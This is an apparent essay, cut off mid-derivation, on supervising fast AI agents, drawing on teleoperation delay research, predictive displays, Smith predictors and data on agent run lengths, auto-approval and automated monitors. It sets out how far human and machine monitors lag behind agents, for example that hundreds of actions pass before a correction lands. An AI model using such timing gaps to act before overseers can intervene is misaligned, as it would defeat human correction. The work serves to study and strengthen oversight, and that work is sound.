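# Overseeing AI agents through predictive models of their behaviour

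## Why delay and speed make oversight hard

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or moving a robot arm. Its overseer is the person or system that watches it and can stop, correct or redirect it. A correction helps only if it arrives while there is still something to correct. Agents now work for hours at a stretch, often faster than anyone can read along, so many corrections arrive late.

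Engineers dealt with late corrections decades earlier in teleoperation, which the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan defines in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* as extending a person's sensing and handling to a remote place. Around 1945, Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Television and electric motors then let the operator work from any distance, but signals took longer to travel as the distance grew. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) put the round trip for a signal between the Earth and the moon, by way of relay satellites, at five to six seconds. One remedy was to steer using a model that predicts what the remote machine is doing now. Whether people overseeing AI agents could use learned predictors of those agents in the same way depends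 first on how delay affects control in general.

### Correcting on old information

Suppose a shower has a long pipe between the mixer tap and the shower head. The bather feels the water, turns the tap, and adjusts it again after feeling the result. Control engineers call this a closed loop because the observed result of one command affects the next. The bather is the controller, and the tap, the pipe and the water in it are the plant, the term for whatever the controller acts on. The delay is the time between an event, such as water leaving the tap too cold, and the moment the response to it takes effect.

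Suppose the water leaves the tap at 30 degrees, the bather wants 38, and every second the bather adjusts the tap by half the difference between the temperature they feel and the one they want. With no pipe, the difference shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1, and the bather is comfortable within three seconds. If the water first has to travel through a pipe that holds three seconds' worth, the tap reaches 38 degrees after two seconds, but the bather still feels water at 30 and keeps turning. By the time water at 38 degrees arrives, the tap is at 48. The bather then turns it down for too long, and the temperature at the tap drops to 26 before climbing past 52. Each swing is wider than the last, even though every adjustment was sensible given what the bather felt.

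A bather can avoid this by correcting more slowly. Removing only a tenth of the error each second brings the water to within one degree of the target with no overshoot, but it takes thirteen seconds instead of three. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes the same trade-off in terms of control theory. Delay makes everything arrive late, and it also caps the closed loop's bandwidth, which is roughly how quickly corrections can follow one another before the loop starts to oscillate. The second effect is easy to overlook, but an operator who accepts that the picture is three seconds old and still corrects at the usual pace will make matters worse.

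Delayed feedback can destabilize machines as readily as people. Some remote-controlled arms push back on the operator's hand with the force that the gripper meets. Sheridan explains that when this push arrives late, it disturbs the hand steering the arm and makes the system unstable.

The bather can also predict the temperature of the water already in the pipe and act on that. This prediction has to reach three seconds ahead, a distance called its horizon. A longer pipe needs a longer horizon.

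### Distance and speed

Distance causes the delay in the shower and moon examples, but the overseer of an AI agent is usually delayed by the time it takes to review what the agent has done. A record of the agent's latest action can cross a network in a fraction of a second. The overseer then has to notice it, read it, work out whether it matters and decide what to do, while the agent carries on.

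Both kinds of lag can be measured by the number of actions the agent takes before a given correction takes effect. If D is the delay and t is the average time between actions, that number is D/t. An agent that acts every 4 seconds under a reviewer who needs 2 minutes to respond takes 120/4 = 30 actions before the response has any effect. A space probe that acts every 4 seconds, at a distance where signals take 2 minutes for the round trip, would also take 30 actions, even if its operator on Earth reacted instantly. Doubling either the probe's rate of action or its distance from Earth would double that number.

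The probe's operator stays 30 actions behind however long the probe runs, but a reviewer who spends 2 minutes on each of the agent's actions falls further behind with every one. After an hour the agent has taken 900 actions and the reviewer has read 30. Speed, unlike distance, therefore forces the reviewer to skip actions, review them in batches, hand some of the reading to a machine or make the agent wait.

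### Move and wait

The classic experiments on delay come from MIT in the 1960s. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a simple remote gripper that moved in two directions. They compared no delay with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to more complex tasks. Without instruction, most operators made a move blind, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next move, a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait". According to McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, people had supposed until then that delay would make remote handling impossible.

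Move-and-wait is slow, but it is predictably slow. In its simplest form the time to finish a task is

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes with no delay, N is the number of waits, d is the delay and r is a short reaction time, which the early work set at 0.2 seconds. T₀ and N both come from watching people do the task without any delay, so an engineer can forecast performance over a link that nobody has built yet. A job that takes 5 seconds directly and needs 12 waits would take 5 + 12 × 3.7, or about 49 seconds, over a delay of 3.5 seconds.

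The number of waits, N, depends on how much precision the task requires. Ferrell found that N rises linearly with the logarithm of the distance to cover divided by the permitted final error, so each halving of that error adds about the same number of waits.

Black tested whether Ferrell's result with a rudimentary gripper also held for a full mechanical arm with six directions of movement. Black delayed the picture on the operator's screen by 3.5 seconds by running video tape from one recorder to another 26 inches away. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in a total of 360 trials. All three adopted the move-and-wait strategy without being taught it. Their first moves were too large in every direction, but they overshot less with practice. Each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay, and completion time rose almost exactly in line with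 the number of waits. The tasks took about ten times as long as they did without delay.

Some of Black's smaller observations apply to oversight more generally. When there was no delay, the students judged depth on the flat screen by jiggling the peg around its target until it looked right. Delay made this impossible, so they lost a source of information as well as time. The final positioning suffered most. Holding still was also hard work, because the operator's breathing alone could shift the arm during a 3.5-second wait.

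A remote operator can wait out a delay only if the arm stays still in the meantime. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, reports that beyond about 1.5 seconds of delay, people tracing a path began to move and pause, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When the experimenters imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent the pauses, errors kept growing with the delay, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. An overseer whose agent keeps working during the review is in the same position as the people who could not pause.

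### Waiting, delegating, predicting

An overseer can easily make an AI agent wait for approval before each action, but the waiting can take far longer than the work. Suppose a job takes 600 actions at 4 seconds each, or 40 minutes, and each review takes 2 minutes. Reviewing every action adds 20 hours. Reviewing after every 30 actions adds only 40 minutes, if a person can read 30 actions in 2 minutes, but the agent can then take up to 30 actions before anyone looks at them.

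The second response is to give the remote machine more autonomy. Sheridan named this supervisory control. The operator issues goals, limits and contingencies instead of steering, and the machine carries them out using its own sensors and reports back. McCandlish built an early version in a computer simulation. The operator could steer a pair of fingers directly or start one of three automatic routines: grasp and lift the block, search for the hole, or lower and release. Direct steering had no effect while a routine ran, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time. The results suggested that the routines gave some advantage when the task was hard to do by hand.

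Sheridan saw a use for supervisory control even on a link with no delay. A gripper that is about to drop something has to react faster than a distant human can, so it has to react on its own. The same speed problem explains why supervisory control looks so much like the way people already use AI agents. But in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, a review of thirty years of such work, Sheridan (1993) recommended high-level supervisory control for "sufficiently predictable tasks". The operator who delegates needs a fair idea of what the machine will do with the instruction.

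The third response is prediction, which aims to keep the operator in the loop without the waits. A model receives the same commands as the remote machine and immediately computes the likely result. A predictive display shows this result to a human, while an automatic controller, such as the classic Smith predictor, uses it internally. The operator then acts on the model's estimate of the machine's current state instead of on delayed feedback, so the quality of their decisions depends on the model's accuracy.

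### How AI agents run and who reviews them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the AI developer's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds, so a reviewer who needs 2 minutes to respond would do so after such a turn had ended. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At an illustrative pace of one action every 4 seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 675 actions.

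Runs reported since then are far longer. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which coding agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. A manager agent approved the plans, and two AI reviewers checked each change. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic that spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with no researcher steering them. If each agent had acted every 4 seconds, the team would have taken 30,000 actions during a 2-minute delay.

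Models are still getting faster. Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and an optional fast mode speeds up text generation by as much as 2.5 times. An agent's whole job speeds up by less, because the model is working for only part of that time. In Blahunka's log, the model was working for only 26% of the night, and the rest included builds, tests and idle gaps. Running the model 2.5 times faster would have shortened that night by about 16%. It would also have packed the agent's actions into denser bursts between the waits, and reviewers fall behind during those bursts.

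People have responded by approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Anthropic found that new users switched to automatic approval of all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to around 9%. In teleoperation terms, they moved from move-and-wait to supervisory control. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

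An interruption rate measures how often people step in, but not whether they do so in time. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In these cases, people were mostly helping the work along.

Correcting an agent late often does little harm, because most actions can be undone. Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its systems, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That averages one in every 125 actions, or about one for every four stretches of 30, but the rate surely varies between agents. An agent that edits code in a sandbox may never take an irreversible action, while one that answers customers takes them regularly. A correction that arrives 30 actions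 late is therefore far less useful to the overseer of the second agent.

Developers use automated checks where human review cannot keep up. Martin reports that in the Fermat experiment an automatic classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. OpenAI has described a similar monitor, which used GPT-5.4 at the time, that reads nearly all the traffic of its internal coding agents and passes the more serious cases to a human within 30 minutes. That is quick for an organisation, but an agent that takes one action every 4 seconds would take 450 actions in 30 minutes.

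Agents will probably work for longer without a human as they become more reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents finished 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without human help in October, up from 13% in March. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

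### The parts side by side

The vocabulary of teleoperation carries over to AI agents roughly as follows.

| Teleoperation | Oversight of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Operator | Overseer: a person, or an AI monitor |
| Plant: the remote arm and the objects it handles | The agent, with the files, accounts and machines it can change |
| Steering command | Instruction, approval, interruption |
| Delayed camera picture | Log of actions, or an alert from a monitor |
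| Signal travel time | Mostly the time to notice, read and decide |
| Move and wait | Approval before each action |
| Supervisory control | A goal and limits, with freedom to interrupt |
| Model of the arm, run ahead of the picture | Learned predictor of the agent's next actions |

The comparison is weakest in the second row. A remote arm under direct control does only what its operator commands, and it stops when the commands stop. An agent supplies most of its own commands, so it keeps acting when its overseer pauses, unless someone has built in a way to make it wait. Predicting an agent also means anticipating decisions it has not yet made, whereas an engineer can predict an arm's motion from mechanics and the commands already on their way to it. No equations of motion exist for an agent's decisions, so the predictor has to learn them from the agent's past behaviour.

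## Displays that show an operator the predicted state

Errors in a model of the remote machine do less harm when the model is used for a predictive display, because the operator still makes every decision and sees the real picture after a delay.

### Drawing the arm ahead of its picture

*Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes the basic design. The operator's hand controller sends each command to the remote arm and to a computer model of the arm at the same time. The model moves immediately, and the computer draws it as a line figure on top of the video.

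Suppose a signal takes 1.5 seconds in each direction. The operator moves the controller at time zero, and the line figure moves immediately. The real arm starts to move at 1.5 seconds, and the video shows it moving at 3 seconds. If the operator then holds still for 3 seconds, the arm in the video should catch up with the line figure, and any gap that remains is an error in the model.

The line figure is ahead of both the video and the arm. The newest video frame shows the arm as it was 1.5 seconds ago, and the figure shows it as it will be 1.5 seconds from now, once the latest command has arrived. The prediction horizon is therefore the full 3-second round trip. This is possible because the operator has already issued every command the arm will carry out in that time.

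Designers can also put the graphics and the video on separate screens. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002), a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, found that almost all recent systems did so. An overlay lets the operator check the model against reality at a glance, but it is hard to keep aligned through every movement and camera view, and poor alignment stresses the operator. With separate screens, the operator works with the graphics and checks the video to see what actually happened.

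The survey also describes the Roseborough dilemma. If the model is poor, commands that work on the screen may make the remote arm miss its target or press too hard. If the model is nearly perfect, an engineer could program the whole task in advance and would not need an operator. Real models fall in between. Penin and Matsumoto treat the display as a source of approximate cues until the real picture arrives, and expect the arm to absorb the remaining error on its own.

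### What operators gained

According to *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, by Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, an early study by Noyes and Sheridan (1984) reported time savings of over 70% on simple handling tasks. Sheridan gave improvements of 50 to 150% for delays of 1 to 3 seconds. These may be gains in speed, since completion time cannot fall by more than 100%. If so, the operators saved between 33% and 60% of their time.

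Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) replaced the line figure with a detailed graphic of the arm, a "phantom robot" that the operator could move in real time. Matheson and colleagues mention a significant improvement in preliminary experiments.

Operators in Japan used the method to steer a robot arm on the satellite ETS-VII from the ground, with a round-trip delay of up to 7 seconds. The link for the robot experiments carried 1.5 megabits per second, enough for one video image refreshed three times a second and another once a second. Penin and Matsumoto consider a predictive display necessary at such delays. They add that prediction is harder in orbit because space arms are light and flexible and have play in their joints, so the joint sensors don't give the tip's exact position. ETS-VII is better evidence that the method is practical in space than of how much time it saves.

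Matheson and colleagues measured the savings with a real rover and a delay of 3 seconds, about the delay in driving a vehicle on the moon from Earth. They built two displays. One cropped and warped the delayed image to approximate the view from the rover's current position. The other drew a green outline on the delayed image where the rover should be now, and white outlines along its path over the last three seconds. Twelve students drove an obstacle course with each display, and also with plain delayed video and with undelayed video.

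Both displays closed at least half the gap between the median times for delayed and undelayed video. The drivers also reported less mental effort and frustration. But they steered no closer to the middle of the gates than they did with plain delayed video, and there was no trend in collisions. Their instructions were to finish as fast as possible without hitting anything, so they may have used the displays to drive faster rather than more accurately.

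In *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery*, Richter, Zhang and colleagues (2018) overlaid the predicted positions of the instruments on the stereo video of a da Vinci surgical robot. Three surgeons and seven novices moved rings between pegs, taking 29.6 seconds on average with no delay and 60.6 seconds with a 1-second delay. The overlay reduced the delayed time to 49.2 seconds, removing a little over a third of the time the delay had added. Errors did not change significantly. Everyone used the overlay last, after practising the task under delay without it, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

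The 19% saving in that study is close to the 20% improvement that Dybvik found with a simple predictive display and 57 participants, as reported in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022). Accuracy can improve too. In *RoboTwin* (2025), operators traced a spiral with a remote robot over a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds. Those who worked from video strayed off the line and overshot, while tracing was steadier with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot that moves with it. This comparison relies on visual inspection of the spirals, so it is weaker evidence than the timed trials.

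### Feeling a modelled surface

Some remote tasks depend on touch. A sonographer scanning an abdomen may press with up to 25 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag, to push gas aside or see under the ribs. Sending the measured force directly back to the operator's hand works only when delays are short. Black and Salcudean (2024), in *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation*, studied a system in which a novice in a headset acts as an expert's remote hand, and found that direct force feedback was stable only for delays below about 200 milliseconds.

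For longer delays they turned to model-mediated teleoperation. Sensors at the remote site measure the surfaces there, and a computer on the operator's side builds a copy of them. When the operator's hand enters a copied surface, a motorized handle pushes back at once, typically like a spring with a damper:

F = k × x + b × v

where x is how far the hand has gone past the surface, v is how fast it is going deeper, k is the stiffness of the surface and b is its damping. The force no longer has to cross the link before the operator feels it. Over a slow link, as Beik-Mohammadi, Kerzel and colleagues (2021), in *Model Mediated Teleoperation with a Hand-Arm Exoskeleton in Long Time Delays*, point out, the operator might otherwise feel a collision well after it had damaged something.

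Contact is harder to predict than free motion because small errors in position turn into forces. In free motion, a 1 millimetre error in the model puts the arm 1 millimetre out of place. If the arm is meant to rest on a surface with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, and the real surface is 1 millimetre closer than the modelled one, an arm that holds its commanded position will press with 10 newtons more than the operator intended. On a surface ten times stiffer, it will press with 100 newtons more. If the real surface is 1 millimetre further away than the modelled one, the operator feels solid contact while the tool touches nothing.

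The model must also cover things the operator does not command, such as the stiffness of an object or whether it has moved. Penin and Matsumoto consider even a rough prediction of contact forces very useful and very difficult to make. Most designs in their survey therefore let the arm yield a little when it meets resistance. This keeps a small modelling error from producing a large force, but the yielding can confuse an operator who does not expect it.

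Touch alone may not be enough, because sonographers steer mainly by the ultrasound image. If they feel the force instantly but see the image late, the two indicate different probe positions. *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (Black, Tirindelli and colleagues, 2025) added a local model of the image. The robot first sweeps the region and sends the recording to the operator's computer. As the operator moves the handle, the computer cuts a slice through the recording at the matching angle and shows it as a preview beside the real, delayed image.

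Fifteen volunteers tried the system with round-trip delays of half a second and one second. Their effort and completion time were as good as with no delay when they had the preview, but not when they had the touch model alone. At the longer delay, the preview also improved their accuracy and control of force. However, the volunteers scanned a training block fixed to a board, whereas a patient breathes and shifts. Black and colleagues plan for this by adding new frames to the recording as they arrive, and suggest using the preview for quick rough positioning and the real image for the slow final adjustment.

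Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues instead handle changes at the remote site. If an object has moved since the operator demonstrated a grasp, a computer there adjusts the grasp in simulation by trial and error until it succeeds, and only then moves the real hand. The operator's model no longer has to be exact, but it also no longer shows exactly what the robot will do.

### Learned displays

Building a model of the surroundings by hand is impractical in places that nobody has measured. In *Predictive Display System for Tele-manipulation using Image-Based Modeling and Rendering*, Deng and Jägersand built the model from camera images instead. Their software reconstructed a coarse shape of the scene from a few hundred video frames and covered it with a texture that varied with the viewing angle. An operator in a headset then saw a synthetic view as soon as they turned their head. One user settled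 on a new viewpoint in about a second with this display, compared with 10 to 15 seconds with delayed video, where they resorted to moving and then waiting for the image to update. Because the test had only one user, it is more a demonstration of the system than a measurement of its benefit.

A neural network trained on video could in principle also predict things that move by themselves, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. *Real-time Video Prediction With Fast Video Interpolation Model and Prediction Training* (2025) proposes a network built for speed that would extrapolate the incoming video by the length of the delay, so that the viewer would notice almost no lag.

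General-purpose video generators are still far from being able to do this. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five publicly released models on scenes from a driving simulator, without extra training. Three models received the last nine frames and two received only the last frame. Each then generated the next eight frames. At 15 frames per second, eight frames cover 533 milliseconds, so a successful model could have hidden a delay of up to about half a second.

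All five models were 20 to 60 times too slow. They took between 1.3 and 3.9 seconds to generate each frame, and a new frame was due every 67 milliseconds. Even the fastest model needed about 10 seconds to predict the next half second.

The models' accuracy varied widely. Khalil and Kwon measured the average difference between predicted and real pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. The best model, LTX 2B, was off by 11.6 at the larger of two image sizes and kept the road and the other vehicles in place with slight blurring. LTX 13B, a larger model from the same family, was off by 19.6. The fastest model, SVD 1.1, was off by about 80, and its scenes broke into fragments. Wan I2V kept the rough layout, but cars and pedestrians gradually drifted from their true positions. Wan VACE strongly distorted the scenes.

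At the smaller image size, SVD's error fell from one frame to the next. The researchers think the output was fading into a generic picture unrelated to the scene in front of the car, rather than becoming more accurate. Someone who checked only the last frame, or only the trend, would have misjudged the model.

The speeds come from a single graphics card running the models as released, so faster hardware and tuning could narrow that gap. A bigger problem is that the benchmark does not compare the models with simply repeating the last frame, so it is unclear whether even an error of 11.6 is better than no prediction. Nobody drove with the predicted video. The models also received pictures but no steering commands, so unlike a classic predictive display, they could not account for a turn the driver had just ordered.

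In *Prescient whole-body teleoperation of humanoid robots*, Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi (2021) had the robot predict the operator instead. Their humanoid robot carried out each movement before the command for it arrived, so that the returning video looked live. The predictor learned from a few recorded examples of each task, six for lifting a box from a low position. After about a second of a new movement, it predicted the hand's path to within roughly 2 centimetres along each axis. After half the movement, the error was about half a centimetre. An operator could use the robot to reach for bottles and move boxes with delays of up to 2 seconds.

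This system's task is the closest of these to predicting an AI agent, because it has to predict a person's choices as well as their consequences. It managed this for familiar movements from a short list of tasks. If an operator changed their mind halfway, the robot would already have acted on the old intention.

### When the display is wrong

In Richter and colleagues' early trials, mismatches of less than a millimetre between the drawn instruments and the video confused users. These mismatches were most obvious when the instruments were still. Their display therefore hides the drawing whenever the predicted and pictured positions are within 5.3 millimetres of each other, so users see plain video during fine work and the prediction during larger movements. This may be why the display did not reduce errors, most of which happened during fine work.

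The same team smoothed the corrections that keep the drawing aligned with the video, because a drawing that jumps about looks untrustworthy. Smoothing makes the display more comfortable to use, but it may remove a sign that the tracking has failed. An operator who works from graphics on a separate screen has even fewer signs to rely on, and may learn of an error only when the video arrives.

The rover displays of Matheson and colleagues had known flaws. They assumed flat ground and a rover that followed its commands properly, and the warped view was distorted during sharp turns. But each prediction started from the latest video, so an error could build up for only about 3 seconds. Drivers also tended to slow down before a sharp turn, which gave the view time to catch up.

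None of this work tests what people do when a usually reliable display gives them a wrong prediction. Richter and colleagues could have tested this with the version of their overlay that lacked live correction, but they left it out of the experiment because it was so inaccurate. Better evidence comes from aircraft cockpits.

In *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) had pilots in a simulator avoid another aircraft using a display that predicted both flight paths. Adding predictive information improved performance and reduced workload. In a second experiment the predictor was occasionally wrong, and the pilots did somewhat worse, especially when it forecast a more complicated conflict. They evidently relied on it a lot, but they knew how unreliable it was and divided their attention fairly well between the prediction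 and the aircraft's actual state.

Student volunteers did much worse in an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When a computer deliberately prompted them to do the wrong thing, they made errors about 65% of the time, even though the flight instruments in front of them contradicted the prompt. The computer gave instructions rather than forecasts, and the students were not pilots, so the two results are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that having the correct data in view is not enough to prevent errors. The pilots also knew how often their predictor failed, and an overseer of an AI agent would need to know this about the predictor they use.

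### Two drives on Mars

Radio signals take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, too long for anyone to steer a rover by hand, even with a predictive display. Human planners normally choose a series of waypoints, send them to the rover and see the results later. For two drives in December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints for NASA's Perseverance rover, using images from orbit and data on terrain slope. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

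Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the commands for Perseverance's AI-planned drive through a simulation before sending them. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the simulation as a "virtual replica of the rover". It checked over 500,000 variables, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, included the rover's projected positions and the hazards along its route.

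The simulation predicted what the rover would do if it followed the plan. Nobody needed to predict what Claude would do, because Claude had finished its work before the check began. The engineers could take as long as they liked to check a fixed list of commands. They made minor changes, including one at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where images taken from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the images Claude had used.

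An overseer can use the same method on any AI agent that submits a complete plan and then stops, if there is a good simulation of whatever the plan will affect. A coding agent that chooses each command after reading the output of the last one never produces such a plan. To simulate its next 30 actions, the overseer would need a model of both the agent and the computer it is working on.

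## How a predictor removes delay from a control loop, and how small errors undo it

An operator with a predictive display can compare the drawing with the video when it arrives. An automatic controller needs a fixed rule for that comparison, and Otto Smith, an electrical engineer, published the classic one in 1957. His method, the Smith predictor, runs a model of the plant twice, with and without the delay. The undelayed copy supplies the prediction, and the delayed copy shows how far off the model has been.

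### The shower with a predictor

With Smith's method, the bather in the earlier example still corrects half the difference every second, but a corrected reading replaces the temperature felt:

corrected reading = temperature felt − delayed model output + undelayed model output

The undelayed output is the predicted temperature at the tap now. The delayed output is the predicted temperature at the shower head now, which depends on how the tap was set three seconds ago.

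Suppose the model is right, the water starts at 30 degrees and the bather wants 38. All three terms are 30 at first, so the bather turns the tap up by 4 degrees. One second later the water still feels like 30, as predicted, but the model's undelayed output is 34. The corrected reading is 30 − 30 + 34 = 34, so the bather adds only 2 degrees. The tap goes to 34, 36 and 37, as it would with no pipe, instead of overshooting to 48 as it did without the predictor. The water at the shower head follows three seconds behind.

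The residual is the temperature felt minus the delayed model output, or the measured outcome minus the outcome predicted for the same moment. Here it is zero. Now suppose the supply cools, so that water leaves the tap 4 degrees colder than the tap's setting. Three seconds later the bather feels 34 where the model predicts 38, so the residual becomes −4. The corrected reading drops to 34, and the bather turns the tap to 40, then 41, then 41.5. The residual stays at −4, so the tap settles at 42, which delivers water at 38.

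### The same steps in symbols

Engineers describe each part of a loop by its transfer function, which gives the factor by which the part scales an oscillation of any given frequency and the amount by which it shifts the oscillation's timing. When parts follow one another, their transfer functions multiply. Let R be the target, U the command, Y the measured output, K the controller, G the plant without its delay, and T the delay. The delay shifts the timing of every oscillation without changing its size.

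Without a predictor, the controller acts on the difference R − Y, so U = K(R − Y), and the plant turns the command into Y = GTU. Combining the two gives

Y/R = KGT / (1 + KGT)

The denominator determines whether the loop is stable. If KGT equals −1 at some frequency, the denominator is zero there and an oscillation at that frequency sustains itself, because each correction arrives just in time to recreate the error. A delay can cause this in an otherwise stable loop by making the corrections late.

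Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives the corresponding result with the predictor in place. The controller now acts on R − F, where F is the corrected reading:

F = Y − GTU + GU

If the model is perfect, Y equals GTU, so the first two terms cancel and F = GU. The controller therefore receives the output of a plant that has no delay, and the response becomes

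Y/R = KG / (1 + KG) × T

T no longer appears in the denominator, so the delay cannot destabilize the loop. An engineer can design K as if there were no delay, and the plant will behave as designed, but one delay late, because T still multiplies the whole response.

For teleoperation, *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables* (2024) gives the same formula with twice the one-way delay in both delayed terms, so the horizon is again the full round trip.

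### What a perfect model cannot do

The model receives only the commands, so it cannot predict a disturbance that comes from anywhere else. If D is a disturbance added to the output, Wafi's equations give

Y/D = 1 − KG / (1 + KG) × T

The 1 is the disturbance itself, which arrives in full. The correction is the term containing T, so it starts one delay later for any choice of K. Similarly, the bather in the shower cannot warm the water already in the pipe.

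This matters more for an AI agent than for a remote arm because the agent supplies most of its own commands. A model that received only the overseer's instructions would leave most of the agent's choices in D.

Smith's design also fails on unstable plants, which move away from their target by themselves, like a broom balanced on a palm. *Modified Smith predictor for unstable linear systems* (2025) describes the original method as suitable only for stable linear plants with known parameters. Hajdu and Insperger (2014), in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, explain the failure algebraically, showing that the plant's own unstable behaviour remains part of the closed loop when the model matches the plant.

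Every command changes the plant and the delayed model by the same amount, so no command can change the residual, which is the difference between them. A small initial residual dies out on its own if the plant is stable, but if the plant is unstable it grows, and the output of the plant, the model or both must then grow without bound.

Hajdu and Insperger found that, as an exception, a Smith predictor can stabilize some unstable plants if its model is so wrong that it represents them as stable. When the error is extreme enough, the controller effectively acts on the delayed measurement instead of the prediction, so they see little practical use for this method.

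The usual remedy is to restart the prediction from every new measurement, running the model forward through the commands already on their way. Krstic (2008), in *Lyapunov Tools for Predictor Feedbacks for Delay Systems*, describes this design as able to stabilize even unstable linear plants with an arbitrarily long known delay. But the prediction becomes more sensitive to errors as the horizon grows. If deviations in the plant double every second, a measurement error of 1 becomes an error of 8 in a three-second prediction.

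### How uncertain the delay can be

Not knowing the delay imposes a harder limit on unstable plants. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, asked how wide a range of delays, starting from zero, a single fixed controller can cope with. A stable plant has no limit, because a controller that does nothing leaves it stable. If the plant has one unstable mode, whose deviations grow at a rate p, the limit is

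longest delay = 2/p

This limit is the simplest case of a formula for more general unstable plants, which Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) restate in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*. Deviations double every 0.69/p seconds, so the limit is about 2.9 doubling times. If deviations double every 10 seconds, no controller of this kind can keep the plant stable at every delay from 0 to 30 seconds.

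Some plants first move the wrong way after a command. This lowers the limit to 2/p − 2/z, where z is larger than p and indicates how quickly the wrong-way movement passes. In one of Ringh and colleagues' examples, p is 0.1081 and z is 10, so the limit drops only from 18.5 to 18.3. The limit falls to zero as z approaches p.

The formula covers linear controllers with fixed settings. Middleton and Miller point to other work in which controllers that vary their settings over time are not subject to the limit. Even for fixed controllers, 2/p is optimistic, because the controller Middleton and Miller use to approach it tolerates almost no other kind of error, and they do not recommend it for practical use.

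### When the model is wrong

Real models never match perfectly. Wafi defines the model error E as the real plant minus the model, with the delay included in each:

E = (real G × real T) − (model G × model T)

The corrected reading then becomes (G + E)U instead of GU, where G is now the model's undelayed plant. The denominator grows an extra factor:

1 + KG + KE = (1 + KG) × (1 + M), where M = KE / (1 + KG)

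With an imperfect model, each command produces a small residual. The controller corrects this residual as if it were a disturbance, and the correction is a new command that produces another residual. M is the factor by which the residual changes on each trip around this loop. If each trip halves the residual, a residual of 1 is followed by 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. If each trip enlarges it, the residuals can build up without limit.

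Wafi proves that the whole loop is stable if the size of M stays below 1 at every frequency, assuming that the plant and its model are both stable and that K would stabilize the model without delay. *A Spectrum-based Filter Design for Periodic Control of Systems with Time Delay* (2025) uses the same test, called a small-gain condition, for a different model-based controller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the loop may still be stable when M is larger than 1 if the residuals arrive at times when they cancel rather than reinforce each other.

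The condition is simpler when the model has the right delay but a proportional error Δ in the plant's behaviour. The size of M is then the size of ΦΔ, where Φ = KG / (1 + KG) is the response the engineer designed before adding the delay. If Φ never exceeds 1, a plant that responds 20% more strongly than its model gives an M of at most 0.2, which is safe. At frequencies too high for the loop to follow, Φ is close to zero, so the model can be badly wrong there without harm.

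If only the delay is wrong, by an amount δ, the size of M at frequency ω is

size of M = size of Φ × 2|sin(ωδ/2)|

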